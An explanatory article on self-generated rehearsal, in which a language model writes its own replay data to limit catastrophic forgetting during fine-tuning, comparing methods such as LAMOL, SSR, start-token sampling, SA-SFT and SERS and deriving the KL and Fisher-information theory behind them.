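# Self-generated rehearsal: using a language model's own text in place of lost training data

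## Forgetting, replay and the problem of missing training data

Self-generated rehearsal is a way of training a language model further without losing the skills it already has. The model writes examples that resemble its old training data, and the developer mixes them with the new material. This replaces real replay, an older and simpler technique that mixes in stored examples of the original data. Real replay prevents much of this forgetting, but for most released models, nobody outside the company that built them has the original data, even when anyone can download the model.

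### How a language model is made, and how it forgets

A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) given the text so far. Developers usually build one in three stages, which Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Models*, a survey of continual learning for such models, set out along with the loss that each stage minimises. Pretraining comes first. The developer feeds the network a vast corpus of books, websites and papers, and adjusts its weights so that it gives more probability to the token that actually comes next. For a text of $T$ tokens $w_1, \dots, w_T$ the loss is

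$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log P(w_t \mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1}),$$

the average negative log-probability of the tokens that occur, or next-token loss for short. The result is a base model, which can continue a text but has little ability to follow an instruction or hold a conversation. Instruction tuning supplies that ability by training the model on instructions paired with good responses, with the loss now measuring the probability of the response given the instruction. Preference tuning then uses human judgements about which of two responses is better. Some developers train a separate reward model on those judgements and use reinforcement learning to steer the language model towards high-scoring responses; others skip the reward model and directly raise the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one.

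All three stages change the same weights, as does any later training by someone else. The new loss doesn't include the old data, so the optimiser will make a change that helps with the new examples even if it ruins an old skill. Researchers call this loss of earlier skills or knowledge forgetting, often catastrophic forgetting. McCloskey and Cohen described it in 1989. *Measuring Catastrophic Forgetting in Neural Networks* (Kemker, McClure and colleagues, 2017) traces it to a conflict between stability and plasticity, because the weights must change for the network to learn anything new, but large changes disrupt what they already encode.

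In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small chat model from Meta, on about 200,000 examples of Verilog, a language for describing computer hardware. The model got better at predicting Verilog, but its average accuracy on three tests of science and general knowledge fell. Writing Verilog does not require knowing less science, but nothing in the training penalised the loss of that knowledge.

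The literature uses "forgetting" in two slightly different senses. Chen and colleagues use it to mean a sharp decline in performance on earlier tasks, while Marek and colleagues use it to mean a change in the model's outputs on earlier data. The two usually occur together, but a model that stops making an old mistake changes its outputs without losing performance. A method that holds the old outputs fixed will therefore preserve the old mistakes too.

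### Real replay, and why it is often impossible

The obvious remedy for forgetting is to keep showing the network its old examples. In *Pseudo-Recursal*, Atkinson, McCane and colleagues (2018) trained an image classifier on three datasets in turn: small photographs of animals and vehicles (CIFAR-10), photographs of house numbers (SVHN) and handwritten digits (MNIST). With ordinary training, accuracy on each old dataset dropped to zero once the network had learned the next. When they mixed all the old images back in, the same network ended slightly better on the old datasets than it had been before. The network had room for all three tasks, so a lack of capacity cannot explain the drop to zero.

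Replay has drawbacks even for developers who hold the original data. The data takes up storage, and Kemker and colleagues point out that retraining on old and new examples together can be slow when a dataset has millions or billions of them. Chen and colleagues add a privacy concern, since a developer who replays raw records has to keep them. Many developers who want to fine-tune a language model don't have the data at all, because the pretraining corpus is often proprietary or unavailable. Marek and colleagues note that this is so for most open-weight models, those whose trained weights the developer has published. For example, anyone may download Llama 3 and fine-tune it, but Meta has not released the text it was trained on, so outsiders cannot replay even one per cent of that text.

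One option is to replace the missing data with public text. Marek and colleagues used text from the pretraining corpus of OLMo 3, a model whose data is public. But substitute text comes from a different distribution than the original, and someone has to guess which public corpus is close enough. The alternative is to get the old examples out of the network itself.

### From random noise to a trained generator

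Anthony Robins proposed this in 1995, under the name pseudorehearsal. Before training on a new task, one feeds the network random inputs and records what it outputs. The pairs of random input and recorded output then go into the training mix. In the notation of Atkinson and colleagues, lightly simplified, the network $h_{\text{new}}$ minimises

$$J = \mathcal{L}\big(h_{\text{new}}(x),\, y\big) + \sum_i \mathcal{L}\big(h_{\text{new}}(\tilde{x}_i),\, h_{\text{old}}(\tilde{x}_i)\big),$$

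where $(x, y)$ is new data, the $\tilde{x}_i$ are random vectors and $h_{\text{old}}$ is the network as it stood before the new task. The second term needs no stored data at all. It only asks that the new network agree with the old one on the random inputs.

It is surprising that noise helps, and accounts differ on how much it did. Marochko, Johard and Mazzara (2017), in *Pseudorehearsal in value function approximation*, credit Robins with almost completely eliminating the interference, while Antonov, Sviatov and Sukhov (2021), in *Continuous learning of spiking networks trained with local rules*, describe the same result as partial help. There is also no settled explanation for why it helps. Marochko and colleagues attribute to the original work the argument that random inputs still produce activity in the deeper layers that is representative of the data the network learned. Frean and Robins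 later analysed single-layer networks and suggested that the random patterns approximate the mean of the inputs, and that training on the mean makes the weight updates for different patterns nearly independent. Atkinson and colleagues offer the simpler explanation that random vectors covered the whole input space in the small problems of the 1990s, so agreement on them determined the network's behaviour everywhere except close to the new task.

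If that is right, the method should fail when the input space is large and real data occupies only a tiny part of it, and it does. Atkinson and colleagues generated 2,048 images of uniform noise and passed them through their classifier, which labelled almost every one a bird or a frog. Rehearsing these images preserved little of what the network had learned, because it preserved the network's responses to noise rather than to real images.

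So the inputs have to look like the old data. Shin, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *Continual Learning with Deep Generative Replay*, trained a second network to produce them. Their system has a solver $S$, which does the tasks, and a generator $G$, which learns to imitate the images seen so far. When task $i$ arrives, the old generator produces imitations of past images, the old solver labels them, and a new solver trains on the mixture with the loss

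$$r\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_i}\big[L(S(x;\theta_i),y)\big] + (1-r)\,\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim G_{i-1}}\big[L(S(x';\theta_i),\,S(x';\theta_{i-1}))\big].$$

Here $D_i$ is the new data, $\theta_i$ is the solver's weights after task $i$, and $r$ is the weight given to the new task. The generator would forget too, so it trains on the same mixture of real and imitated images.

Shin and colleagues also wrote down the loss they cared about, which measures performance on the old tasks. It uses real past inputs and true labels, whereas the training loss uses generated inputs and the old solver's answers. Each substitute can introduce errors independently. The generator may leave out or distort part of the old data, and the old solver's answers may be wrong.

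Training on generated data did little harm when the images were easy. In one test, a solver trained on real handwritten digits reached 98.81 per cent accuracy. After four more generations, each trained from scratch only on the output of the one before, accuracy was 98.56 per cent. When a solver moved from handwritten digits to house numbers, replaying generated images preserved the old skill as well as replaying stored real images did. The old solver labelled both sets of images, so this comparison tests only the inputs. Replaying noise instead failed even on handwritten digits. Performance fell somewhat when the tasks were successive classes of house numbers, and Shin and colleagues concede that the method depends heavily on the quality of the generator.

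Atkinson and colleagues arrived at nearly the same design, and their model lost only 1.67 percentage points on CIFAR-10 after training on two further datasets. They also compared the generator with 1,500 stored images that used the same amount of memory. The generator retained 9.6 points more on CIFAR-10 and 13.11 more on the house numbers. However, it required training a second network, and training took considerably longer.

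### One model as solver and generator

The generator can be part of the main network. *An Introduction to Lifelong Supervised Learning* (2022) describes an image model by van de Ven and colleagues that combines the two and replays internal representations instead of whole inputs. Combining them is even more natural with text, as *LAMOL* (Sun, Ho and Lee, 2019) showed with the smallest version of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019.

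The method casts every task as a passage, a question and an answer, and trains the model on each example with two losses at once. One covers the answer, given the passage and question. The other, with a weight of 0.25, covers the whole example, following a special token that means "generate". Before each new task, the model is prompted repeatedly with that token to write imitations of the earlier tasks, up to a set fraction of the size of the new dataset. The program discards any output that doesn't contain exactly one answer marker, which removes at most 1 per cent of outputs. If all tasks share a single "generate" token, each round dilutes the oldest task. When the set fraction is 1 per cent, for example, the first task makes up about 1 per cent of the data during the second task and about 0.01 per cent during the third. Giving every task its own token keeps the earlier tasks' shares equal.

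The scores below are out of 100 and are averaged over all tasks after training on the last one. The three-task scores are also averaged over six task orders. The generated examples come from the version with a token for each task.

| Training | Three tasks | Five tasks, largest first | Five tasks, smallest first |
|---|---|---|---|
| One task after another, no replay | 39.3 | 51.5 | 45.4 |
| Generated examples, 20% | 79.5 | 74.3 | 76.9 |
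| Real examples, 5% | 79.4 | 74.5 | 75.9 |
| Real examples, 20% | 81.0 | 76.0 | 78.2 |
| All tasks together | 81.5 | 76.6 | 76.6 |

Replay prevents most of the forgetting. Learning to generate examples is not enough, since a model that trained on both losses but replayed nothing scored 42.9 on the three tasks. Sun and colleagues conclude that real examples are much more efficient, because replaying 5 per cent of them scored higher than replaying 20 per cent of generated ones. But the difference was only 0.2 points in one task order, and with the order reversed the generated examples scored one point higher. The evidence for real examples is stronger at equal quantities, where they lead by 1.3 to 1.7 points in all three columns.

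The generated examples are odd. Sun and colleagues list as normal an encyclopedia-style passage that dates the Gaddafi regime in Libya to the 1850s. Other examples belong to the wrong task, such as a database query that follows the token for reading comprehension. Sun and colleagues trained the model on all of these examples. The test scores could hardly reflect the false history, because the reading task only requires the model to find an answer in the given passage.

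LAMOL was possible because language models in general can generate text that resembles their training data. An image classifier learns to map pictures to labels and cannot produce pictures, which is why Shin's system needed a generator. A language model learns, through the next-token loss, to match the probabilities with which tokens follow one another in its corpus, so sampling from it one token at a time produces text that approximates the corpus. Marek and colleagues build on this property: because the model can sample from something close to its own training distribution, a rough form of the missing data is still available. Recovering that data is harder with a chat model, which has usually been trained on the responses and not on the users' prompts. Recent methods such as Self-Synthesized Rehearsal (SSR) and Self-Augmented Supervised Fine-Tuning (SA-SFT) obtain their prompts in different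 ways.

### Preventing, repairing and improving

The aim in all of these experiments was to keep the model from losing a skill. The model still had the skill when it wrote the rehearsal data, and success was judged against the reference model, a frozen copy from before the new training. The same problem arises in preference tuning, where the loss is called the alignment tax.

Repairing forgetting differs from preventing it because a model that has forgotten a task also tends to forget how to write examples of it. Sun and colleagues saw this when they generated too few examples. Restoring a damaged model from self-generated text therefore requires a copy saved before the forgetting. Skills can also return without rehearsal. In the five-task runs, a model that had forgotten a reading-comprehension task partly recovered it when trained on a similar one, so a rising score is weak evidence that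 a repair method worked.

Improving on the starting model is a different goal from preserving its skills. According to Marek and colleagues, Kotha and Liang found in 2026 that replaying pretraining data during fine-tuning can help a model learn the new task from less data. That result is only weak evidence about how well the model retains old tasks. Rehearsal on the reference model's own outputs trains the model to agree with the reference model, but doesn't directly train it to do better. When a fine-tuned model scores higher on average than the starting model, the new data may well be the reason, and an old skill can still have got worse.

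Preventing forgetting is the use that matters most to people who fine-tune released models. Whether self-generated rehearsal is a fair replacement for real replay here depends on how much skill it keeps by comparison, and on whether it also keeps the old model's biases and errors. LAMOL's gap to real replay was under two points, but on a very small model and a handful of narrow tasks, far from the broad abilities of a chat model. If the old model writes both the examples and the answers, its biases and errors can pass into the rehearsal data and then into the new model. This is called bias carry-over, or bias amplification if a bias comes out stronger than it was in the reference model.

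## How a model is made to write its own rehearsal data

LAMOL could get old examples out of GPT-2 because it had trained the model with a special token that meant "generate". A finished model that a developer downloads has no such token, but it will continue whatever text it is given, so each recipe for self-generated rehearsal begins with choosing what to give it. The recipes also differ in which copy of the model writes the answers, how much of the output the developer discards, and how the developer uses the rest in the new training.

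### Continuing a few old examples

Huang, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models with Self-Synthesized Rehearsal*, put old examples in the prompt. Their method, SSR, assumes a developer who trains a model on several tasks in turn, one per stage. Write $\theta^{(0)}$ for the model before the first task, $\theta^{(t-1)}$ for the model just before stage $t$, and $d^{(t)}$ for the new data of that stage. With real replay, the developer would add a random fraction of each earlier dataset to $d^{(t)}$. SSR adds a generated set $\hat d^{(i)}$ for each earlier task instead, so that the training data becomes

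$$\hat D^{(t)} = d^{(t)} \cup \bigcup_{i=1}^{t-1} \hat d^{(i)}.$$

Before stage $t$, the developer builds the generated set for the task that the model has just learned:

1. Take two demonstrations, each an input with its answer, and place them one after the other in the prompt of $\theta^{(0)}$. The model continues with a third example of the same kind, $(\hat x, \hat y)$. Reordering the demonstrations and sampling again produces more.
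2. Discard the answer $\hat y$. Give the input $\hat x$ alone to the latest model, $\theta^{(t-1)}$, and record its answer $\bar y$.
3. Sort the pairs $(\hat x, \bar y)$ into 20 clusters and keep those nearest the cluster centres, up to 10 per cent of the size of the original dataset.
4. Train $\theta^{(t-1)}$ on the new data and all the generated sets together.

The first step relies on in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a pattern from examples in its prompt without any change to its weights. Huang and colleagues use the original model for this step because fine-tuning on specific tasks tends to damage that ability. For example, a model just fine-tuned on translation for three epochs might translate the examples instead of writing a new one.

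The original model's answer is a guess based on two examples, because it has never trained on the old task. The latest model has, so its answer reflects the skill that the developer wants to keep. Huang and colleagues call this second step refinement, which is slightly misleading because the latest model receives only the question, not the draft answer. Shin and colleagues used a similar arrangement for images, where one network produced the inputs and another labelled them, but here both networks are versions of the same language model.

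The developer carries out the second step for the first task as soon as the model has learned that task, so the answers come from the model before training on later tasks can weaken the skill. The developer reuses the resulting set at every later stage, and therefore still has to store old examples, although they are generated ones.

For the third step, the developer turns each pair into a vector, so that similar texts lie close together. The k-means algorithm then places 20 centres among the vectors, assigns each vector to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its group, and repeats the last two steps until the groups settle. The developer draws examples from every cluster for variety and prefers those near the centres, which removes the oddest ones. In the experiments each task had 2,000 training examples, so the generated set held 200, or about ten per cluster if the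 clusters contributed equally. This step doesn't check whether answers are right, and a wrong answer in the usual form can lie as close to a centre as a correct one. Random selection worked about as well as clustering.

SSR's main requirement is that someone has kept a few real training examples. In the experiments, Huang and colleagues drew the demonstrations from 1 per cent of the real training data, which is 20 examples per task. Twenty examples are enough for 380 different ordered pairs, and random sampling gives many continuations of each pair. The model trains on no real examples from old tasks, but the prompts still need them, so the survey by Chen and colleagues is only partly right to credit SSR with eliminating the need to store real training samples. An outsider with a downloaded model may not have even 20 examples of its secret training data.

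Huang and colleagues tested several ways of relaxing this requirement, and none changed the results much. They replaced the demonstrations with examples of the same task that had not been in the training set, to stand in for examples a developer might write by hand. They also tried demonstrations that contained only the inputs. These substitutes still came from the same public collection of tasks as the originals, so they matched the originals better than a developer could expect to match a secret dataset by guessing.

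The developer also needs the earlier checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights. "Base model" here means the model the developer had before the first task, which in some of the experiments was already a chat model. To preserve the chat training itself, the developer needs a copy from before that training. Huang and colleagues tried this with Alpaca-7b, which is Meta's Llama-7b fine-tuned on about 52,000 instructions. Llama-7b wrote new instructions from a sample of 0.1 per cent of the real ones, and Alpaca-7b answered them. When the right checkpoint is missing, another model can write the instructions, as Llama-7b did in one variant for the newer Llama-2-7b.

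### Starting from an empty page

Marek and colleagues use no demonstrations. They give the frozen reference model only the token that marks the start of a text, then sample one token at a time, appending each to the text until it reaches a fixed length.

In pretraining, the start token comes before a document, so the model has learned to predict how documents begin. Text sampled from the start token should look like a random document from the corpus.

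This also worked with Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, although it is less obvious that it should work after instruction tuning. The first three texts that Marek and colleagues show from that model open with the title of a medical trial, a remark about the origins of Cinderella, and the import lines of a Python program. None of them reads like a chatbot's reply, probably because of the prompt's format. In chat training, markers around each message identify the speaker, so a start token without those markers looks like the beginning of a pretraining document.

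Loss masking, the usual practice of computing the chat-training loss only on the assistant's words, may also help. Chat training then doesn't directly change the model's prediction of what follows the start token, though it can still do so indirectly because all predictions share the same weights. Marek and colleagues themselves say the approach works "surprisingly well", and the evidence for chat models comes from this one small model.

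Marek and colleagues object to rehearsing a chat model's answers to thousands of questions because the prompts would have to cover the whole pretraining distribution, and it isn't clear how anyone would collect such a set. Because of loss masking, the model may not be able to supply the prompts either. Even with better prompts, a chatbot's explanation of a clinical trial would be a different kind of text from the journal article, and a corpus contains articles, source code and fairy tales as well as explanations of them.

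Marek and colleagues ran most of their experiments on small models they had pretrained themselves, and in these they replaced the start token with an identifier for each dataset. Suppose a model is trained on English and then fine-tuned on Spanish. A plain start token doesn't indicate which language follows, so the model's loss on English text would rise even if it had forgotten no English. The identifier removes this ambiguity. Released models usually have no such identifiers, so anyone who downloads one has to accept whatever mixture of documents the start token produces.

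The generated texts then enter training through a second loss term:

$$L_{\text{total}} = L_{\text{new}} + \lambda L_{\text{replay}}.$$

Here $L_{\text{new}}$ is the next-token loss on the new data, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly the rehearsal counts. At each step, the program draws one batch of new examples and a separate batch of generated texts, by default a quarter of the size. The replay loss can be the ordinary next-token loss, which treats each sampled token as the correct one. It can also be the KL loss, which compares the two models' predictions for every token $v$ in the vocabulary:

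$$L_{\text{KL}} = \sum_t \sum_v P_{\text{ref}}(v \mid w_{<t}) \log \frac{P_{\text{ref}}(v \mid w_{<t})}{P_{\theta}(v \mid w_{<t})}.$$

The loss is zero when the model in training, $P_\theta$, predicts exactly what the reference model, $P_{\text{ref}}$, predicts. Computing it requires the reference model's probabilities at every position, so the developer must either keep the frozen copy running during training or save those probabilities beforehand. The next-token loss requires only the generated text. For an experiment on training time, Marek and colleagues used the simplest arrangement, in which they put new and generated texts in one batch and applied a single next-token loss.

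This recipe needs no old examples, no written prompts and no filter. It also works for models that are too weak to continue demonstrations reliably. But the developer can't target a particular skill. For example, someone who wants to preserve how a chat model answers questions will get mostly documents instead of exchanges with a user.

### Letting the chat model write the user's message

Rehearsing conversations requires questions as well as answers, and a chat model can write both. Every chat model has a template, a fixed set of markers showing where the user's message begins and ends and where the reply should start. *Magpie* (2024) introduced the method of giving the model only the part of the template that precedes a user's message. The model then writes what naturally comes next, which is a user's message. The program adds the markers that end the user's turn and begin the assistant's,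 and the model writes a reply. Argilla, whose distilabel software includes the method, notes that repeating the process produces a conversation of several turns.

Magpie was designed to create instruction datasets for training other models, but it can also generate rehearsal data. It requires no seed questions or carefully written prompt, only the model's template, which is public for open-weight models because users need it to run them properly.

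Accounts differ on why the method works. Argilla says the model learns during chat training that an instruction follows the opening marker. But if the developer masked the loss on users' messages, as Marek and colleagues say is typical, the model was never trained directly to predict them. *Magpie* gives the more general explanation that the model is autoregressive, meaning it extends whatever text it receives, so it follows the opening of a user's turn with a user's message. Success varies between model families. The method worked on Llama-3-Instruct, but a later team found it not fully compatible with the Llama 2 models. Anyone who plans to use it should read a few hundred outputs first.

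That later team was Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Talking to Yourself*, who are not the group behind LAMOL. They turned the trick into a rehearsal method, SA-SFT. If the new dataset has $N$ examples, the developer chooses a mix ratio $\rho$ and has the frozen model $f_0$ write $M = \rho N$ pairs before any new training begins:

$$x'_j \sim f_0(\cdot \mid p_j), \qquad y'_j \sim f_0(\cdot \mid x'_j), \qquad j = 1,\dots,M.$$

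The prompt $p_j$ is the opening part of the chat template, $x'_j$ is the question that the model writes after it, and $y'_j$ is the same model's answer. For Llama 2, Sun and colleagues replaced the template with a bait prompt, an ordinary request for questions ("Give me some questions about everyday life"). They took this approach from Crescent, their earlier work on whether models can improve themselves. A bait prompt changes what the model rehearses because the developer, rather than the model, picks the subject, and everyday life is a narrow part of what a chat model can discuss.

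The generated pairs go straight into the new dataset. In the main experiments, $\rho$ was 1, so 10,000 generated pairs joined 10,000 examples of five new tasks. Training then minimises the ordinary next-token loss, averaged over the combined data:

$$\frac{1}{(1+\rho)N}\Big[\sum_{(x,y)\in D_{\text{task}}}\ell(f(x),y) + \sum_{(x,y)\in D_{\text{self}}}\ell(f(x),y)\Big].$$

Unlike the method of Marek and colleagues, this procedure does not give the rehearsal its own weight, so a developer who wants more rehearsal generates more pairs. The procedure changes nothing else about the training, and the frozen copy is no longer needed once the model has written the pairs.

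Sun and colleagues give default sampling settings of temperature 0.7, top-p 0.9 and at most 256 tokens. Temperature controls how strongly sampling favours the more likely tokens. At temperature $\tau$, a token with probability $p_i$ gets the new probability $p_i^{1/\tau} / \sum_k p_k^{1/\tau}$. Marek and colleagues use a temperature of 1, which leaves the probabilities unchanged. At 0.7, if the model gives one token a probability of 90 per cent and another 10 per cent, the second falls to about 4 per cent. Top-p sampling then keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities total at least 90 per cent, so in this case the second token can never appear. Text sampled this way contains fewer of the model's rarer choices than text sampled from its full distribution.

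It isn't clear, however, where Sun and colleagues used these settings. In describing their experiments, they say they used the settings published with Magpie for the Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models, and followed the Crescent paper for the Llama 2 models. Those groups include all five models in the main comparison. Anyone repeating the work would have to check the Magpie and Crescent settings too.

SA-SFT generates its dialogues without using the new task and keeps all of them, although the paper at one point calls them "task-aware, lightly curated". If a length limit cuts an answer off mid-sentence, the model trains on the fragment. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that a weak model may write repetitive dialogues, and that the output can contain errors, unsafe text or biases from the original model. They suggest removing duplicates and screening for toxic content in practical use.

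### Changing who writes the answers

SA-SFT has one model write everything, while SSR uses two versions of the model. In *Self-Evolving Pseudo-Rehearsal for Catastrophic Forgetting with Task Similarity in LLMs*, Wang, Ding and colleagues (2025) argue that methods like SSR often generate questions that fit the real tasks poorly, with unstable answers. Their method, SERS, writes inputs and answers separately, and combines two versions of the model to produce the answers. It creates the inputs with templates and semantic masking, which hides meaningful parts of a text so that new content can replace them. This keeps the form of the old task while varying the content, but it requires a template or some sample text to mask.

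SERS generates answers by blending the outputs of the base and fine-tuned models, to keep the answers from becoming too specialised. SSR relies entirely on the latest model at this step, so any flaw the model acquired in the last round of fine-tuning goes into the rehearsal data.

SERS also adjusts how strongly training preserves the old behaviour, according to how similar the tasks are. It measures similarity with the Wasserstein distance, roughly the least total movement needed to turn one distribution into another. A fixed penalty, such as the constant $\lambda$ in the method of Marek and colleagues, has the same strength whether the new task is closely related or completely unfamiliar.

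Ding and Wang (2025), in *Improved Supervised Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models to Mitigate Catastrophic Forgetting*, use outside models to help write the rehearsal data. They start with Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which they call the base model although it has already been through chat training. As in Magpie, they give it the marker that opens a user's turn, and they collect 100,000 of the instructions it writes. The Llama model and two strong outside models (they give GPT-4 and Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as examples) then write three answers each to every instruction. Each model scores all nine answers from 1 to 5 for qualities such as helpfulness and clarity, which makes 2.7 million scores in all, and the answer with the highest average goes into the dataset. The final training mix is 83 per cent reconstructed data and 17 per cent new medical questions and answers.

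Ding and Wang describe the first step as reconstructing the instructions on which the model originally trained. Outsiders can't test this hypothesis directly because Meta has not released the originals, and there is some reason to doubt it. Ding and Wang found a large share of coding, mathematics and reasoning in their sample, but *Magpie*, which applied the same method to Llama 3 models, reports only a small proportion of reasoning instructions in its main datasets and attributes weaker results on reasoning tasks to this. The two projects may have categorized or filtered instructions differently. Either way, the template produces a sample of what the model tends to write as a user, which may not match what it saw in training.

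The committee also changes the purpose of the data. Only the instructions are sure to come from the model being trained, and Ding and Wang acknowledge that using stronger models amounts to knowledge distillation, in which one model learns from the outputs of another. Choosing the most helpful of nine answers may well improve the model, but it is a less direct way of preserving the model's existing behavior, because the winning answer may be one that the model would never have given. Ding and Wang also tested a version without the committee that is essentially the same as SA-SFT: the Llama model answers each instruction once, without filtering.

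### One example through SSR and SA-SFT

Suppose a developer has trained a chat model on 2,000 examples to answer questions about short stories, and has kept 20 of those examples. The developer now needs to train the model on 2,000 translations from English to Spanish. The table shows how one invented example changes through each recipe.

| Step | SSR | SA-SFT |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Two of the 20 saved stories, with their questions and answers | The marker that opens a user's turn |
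| Model that writes the question | The chat model as it was before the story training | The story-trained model |
| Question | "Lena cooked some rice and ate the last of it twelve days later. That night she felt ill. Why?" | "How long does cooked rice keep in the fridge?" |
| Draft answer | "Because it was night." The developer discards it. | None |
| Final answer, from the story-trained model | "The rice had probably gone off." | "About two weeks." |
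| Selection | Kept if it lies near the centre of its cluster | Kept |
| Training data | 2,000 translations and 200 generated examples | 2,000 translations and 2,000 generated examples |

The SSR example trains the model to work out an answer from a short passage, the skill the developer wanted to protect, while the SA-SFT example trains it in general conversation. A set of 2,000 SA-SFT pairs might not include a single question about a story, so SA-SFT is better suited to keeping a chat model's broad abilities than to protecting a particular old task. Generated text makes up one in eleven examples under SSR and half under SA-SFT, though SSR's share would grow with each further task.

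The advice about rice is wrong, since cooked rice keeps for only a few days, but SA-SFT still trains the model on it. If the story-trained model had made the same mistake under SSR, SSR would have done little to keep it out of the training data, because SSR's selection step favours typical examples and doesn't check facts.

### What each recipe needs from outside

A developer who has only a downloaded chat model can use start-token sampling or SA-SFT. SSR and SERS require some knowledge of the old tasks, and the full version of Ding and Wang's method requires access to two other strong models.

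| Recipe | Demonstrations | Prompt | Earlier checkpoint | Filtering or correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSR | Two at a time, drawn from 1% of the real data in the main experiments | The demonstrations themselves | The model from before the first task; another model can stand in | Latest model answers again; clustering, which is optional |
| Start-token sampling | None | The start token alone | None beyond a frozen copy of the current model, which the KL loss also uses during training | None |
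| SA-SFT | None | Part of the chat template, or a bait prompt | None beyond the current model, which writes the data before training | None |
| SERS | A template or sample text to mask | Masked templates | The base model, for its share of the answers | Answers blended from the base and fine-tuned models |
| Ding and Wang | None | Part of the chat template | None, but two outside models | Three models score nine answers and keep the best |

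## What theory says about training on a model's own samples

Training a model on its own text has no average effect at the start of training. The text was sampled from the model's own probabilities, so no other set of probabilities would, on average, predict it better. Rehearsal takes effect only once the new task has begun to change the model.

### A measure of distance from the reference model

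Rehearsal adds $\lambda L_{\text{replay}}$ to the loss on the new task. With next-token loss on the reference model's own texts, the replay term is, on average,

$$ L_{\text{replay}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{\text{ref}}}\big[-\log p_\theta(x)\big].$$

Here $\theta$ are the weights, $p_{\text{ref}}(x)$ is the probability that the reference model gives to a whole text $x$, and the expectation is an average over texts sampled from that model. In SA-SFT, $\lambda$ equals the mix ratio $\rho$, apart from an overall factor.

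Marek and colleagues show that this next-token loss differs from a KL divergence only by a constant. Adding and subtracting $\log p_{\text{ref}}(x)$ inside the average gives

$$L_{\text{replay}}(\theta) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{p_{\text{ref}}}\big[-\log p_{\text{ref}}(x)\big]}_{\text{entropy of the reference model}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{p_{\text{ref}}}\left[\log \frac{p_{\text{ref}}(x)}{p_\theta(x)}\right]}_{\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,p_\theta)}.$$

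The entropy doesn't depend on $\theta$, so training minimizes the forward KL divergence from the reference model to the model in training. The identity holds only if the developer samples at temperature 1 without truncation, because otherwise the texts don't come from $p_{\text{ref}}$.

"Forward" means that the average runs over the reference model's texts. The divergence therefore penalises dropping an old behaviour more than adding a new one, which suits a method meant to prevent forgetting. If the reference model gives a continuation a probability of 10 per cent and the new model gives it only 0.1 per cent, while the other continuations keep their relative probabilities, the divergence is 0.37. If the new model instead raises a continuation from 0.1 to 10 per cent, the divergence is only 0.10.

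Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) break the divergence down by position in *A Model Can Help Itself*, a study of models that train on their own answers to reasoning problems. For every possible opening of a text, they take the KL divergence between the two models' next-token distributions and weight it by how often the reference model produces that opening. The sum of these weighted terms equals the full divergence. Changing the model's predictions therefore has little effect on the divergence in contexts that the reference model would almost never write, such as the middle of a file in an unfamiliar programming language.

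*MIXSD* (2026), a paper on teaching models new facts, defines forgetting as the rise in loss on the reference model's own samples. That rise equals the KL divergence by the identity above, so self-generated rehearsal directly minimises forgetting in this sense. But this definition, like that of Marek and colleagues, also counts correcting a mistake as forgetting.

### No pull at the starting point

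Before the first update, the model in training equals the reference model. The average gradient of the log-probability is then

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x)\big] = \sum_x p_\theta(x)\,\frac{\nabla_\theta\, p_\theta(x)}{p_\theta(x)} = \nabla_\theta \sum_x p_\theta(x) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0.$$

At the first training step, the updates from a model's own samples cancel on average. This is a standard lemma, and *Sample What You Say* (2026) includes a short proof. The probabilities of all possible texts sum to 1 whatever the weights are, so no change in the weights can raise them all at once. When the samples are mixed with data for a new task, the first step is therefore, on average, the one that the new task alone would produce.

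Once the new task has moved the weights by a small amount $\Delta$, the updates no longer cancel. Li and colleagues show that the average update from rehearsal is then approximately proportional to $-F\Delta$, where the Fisher information matrix $F$ measures how strongly each small change of the weights alters the model's predictions. Rehearsal therefore pulls the weights back toward the reference model, and the pull grows with the distance moved and with how much the movement alters the old predictions. There is almost no pull in directions that leave those predictions unchanged, so a model with enough spare capacity can still learn the new task.

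*MIXSD* offers some evidence for this picture. In its experiments, the distance the weights moved was a poor guide to forgetting, but the same distance weighted by Fisher information correlated with forgetting much more strongly. However, the approximation holds only near the reference model, and Li and colleagues caution that it doesn't describe the whole path of their optimiser, AdamW, which rescales gradients.

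Training settles where the gradients of the rehearsal loss and the new-task loss cancel. A larger $\lambda$ moves that point closer to the reference model, but no finite $\lambda$ prevents all change when the two losses conflict.

### Hard and soft targets

The gradient is zero only on average, so a single sample can still push the model in the wrong direction. Suppose that after the words "The capital is a large", the reference model gives "city" a probability of 60 per cent, "port" 30 per cent and "town" 10 per cent. A network computes a raw score, called a logit, for each token and converts the scores into probabilities. A training step changes each logit in proportion to the target probability minus the current one. With next-token loss, the target is 1 for the sampled token and 0 for the others. If the model is still identical to the reference model, the changes are as follows, before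 they are multiplied by the learning rate.

| Token in the sample | How often | Change to "city" | Change to "port" | Change to "town" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "city" | 60% | +0.4 | −0.3 | −0.1 |
| "port" | 30% | −0.6 | +0.7 | −0.1 |
| "town" | 10% | −0.6 | −0.3 | +0.9 |
| Weighted average | | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Training on sampled tokens changes the model with every sample, even when it already matches the reference model. KL loss instead uses the reference model's probabilities (for example, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1) as the target, so the change is exactly zero each time.

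Now suppose the new task has shifted the model to 50, 40 and 10 per cent. KL loss changes the logits by +0.1, −0.1 and 0, which is the right correction. Next-token loss gives the same correction on average, but individual samples vary widely. In 40 per cent of them the token isn't "city", and the step lowers the logit for "city" by 0.5 when it should rise. The standard deviation of the change to "city" is 0.49, nearly five times the correction itself. Averaging about 100 samples of this position would reduce the random error to half the size of the correction.

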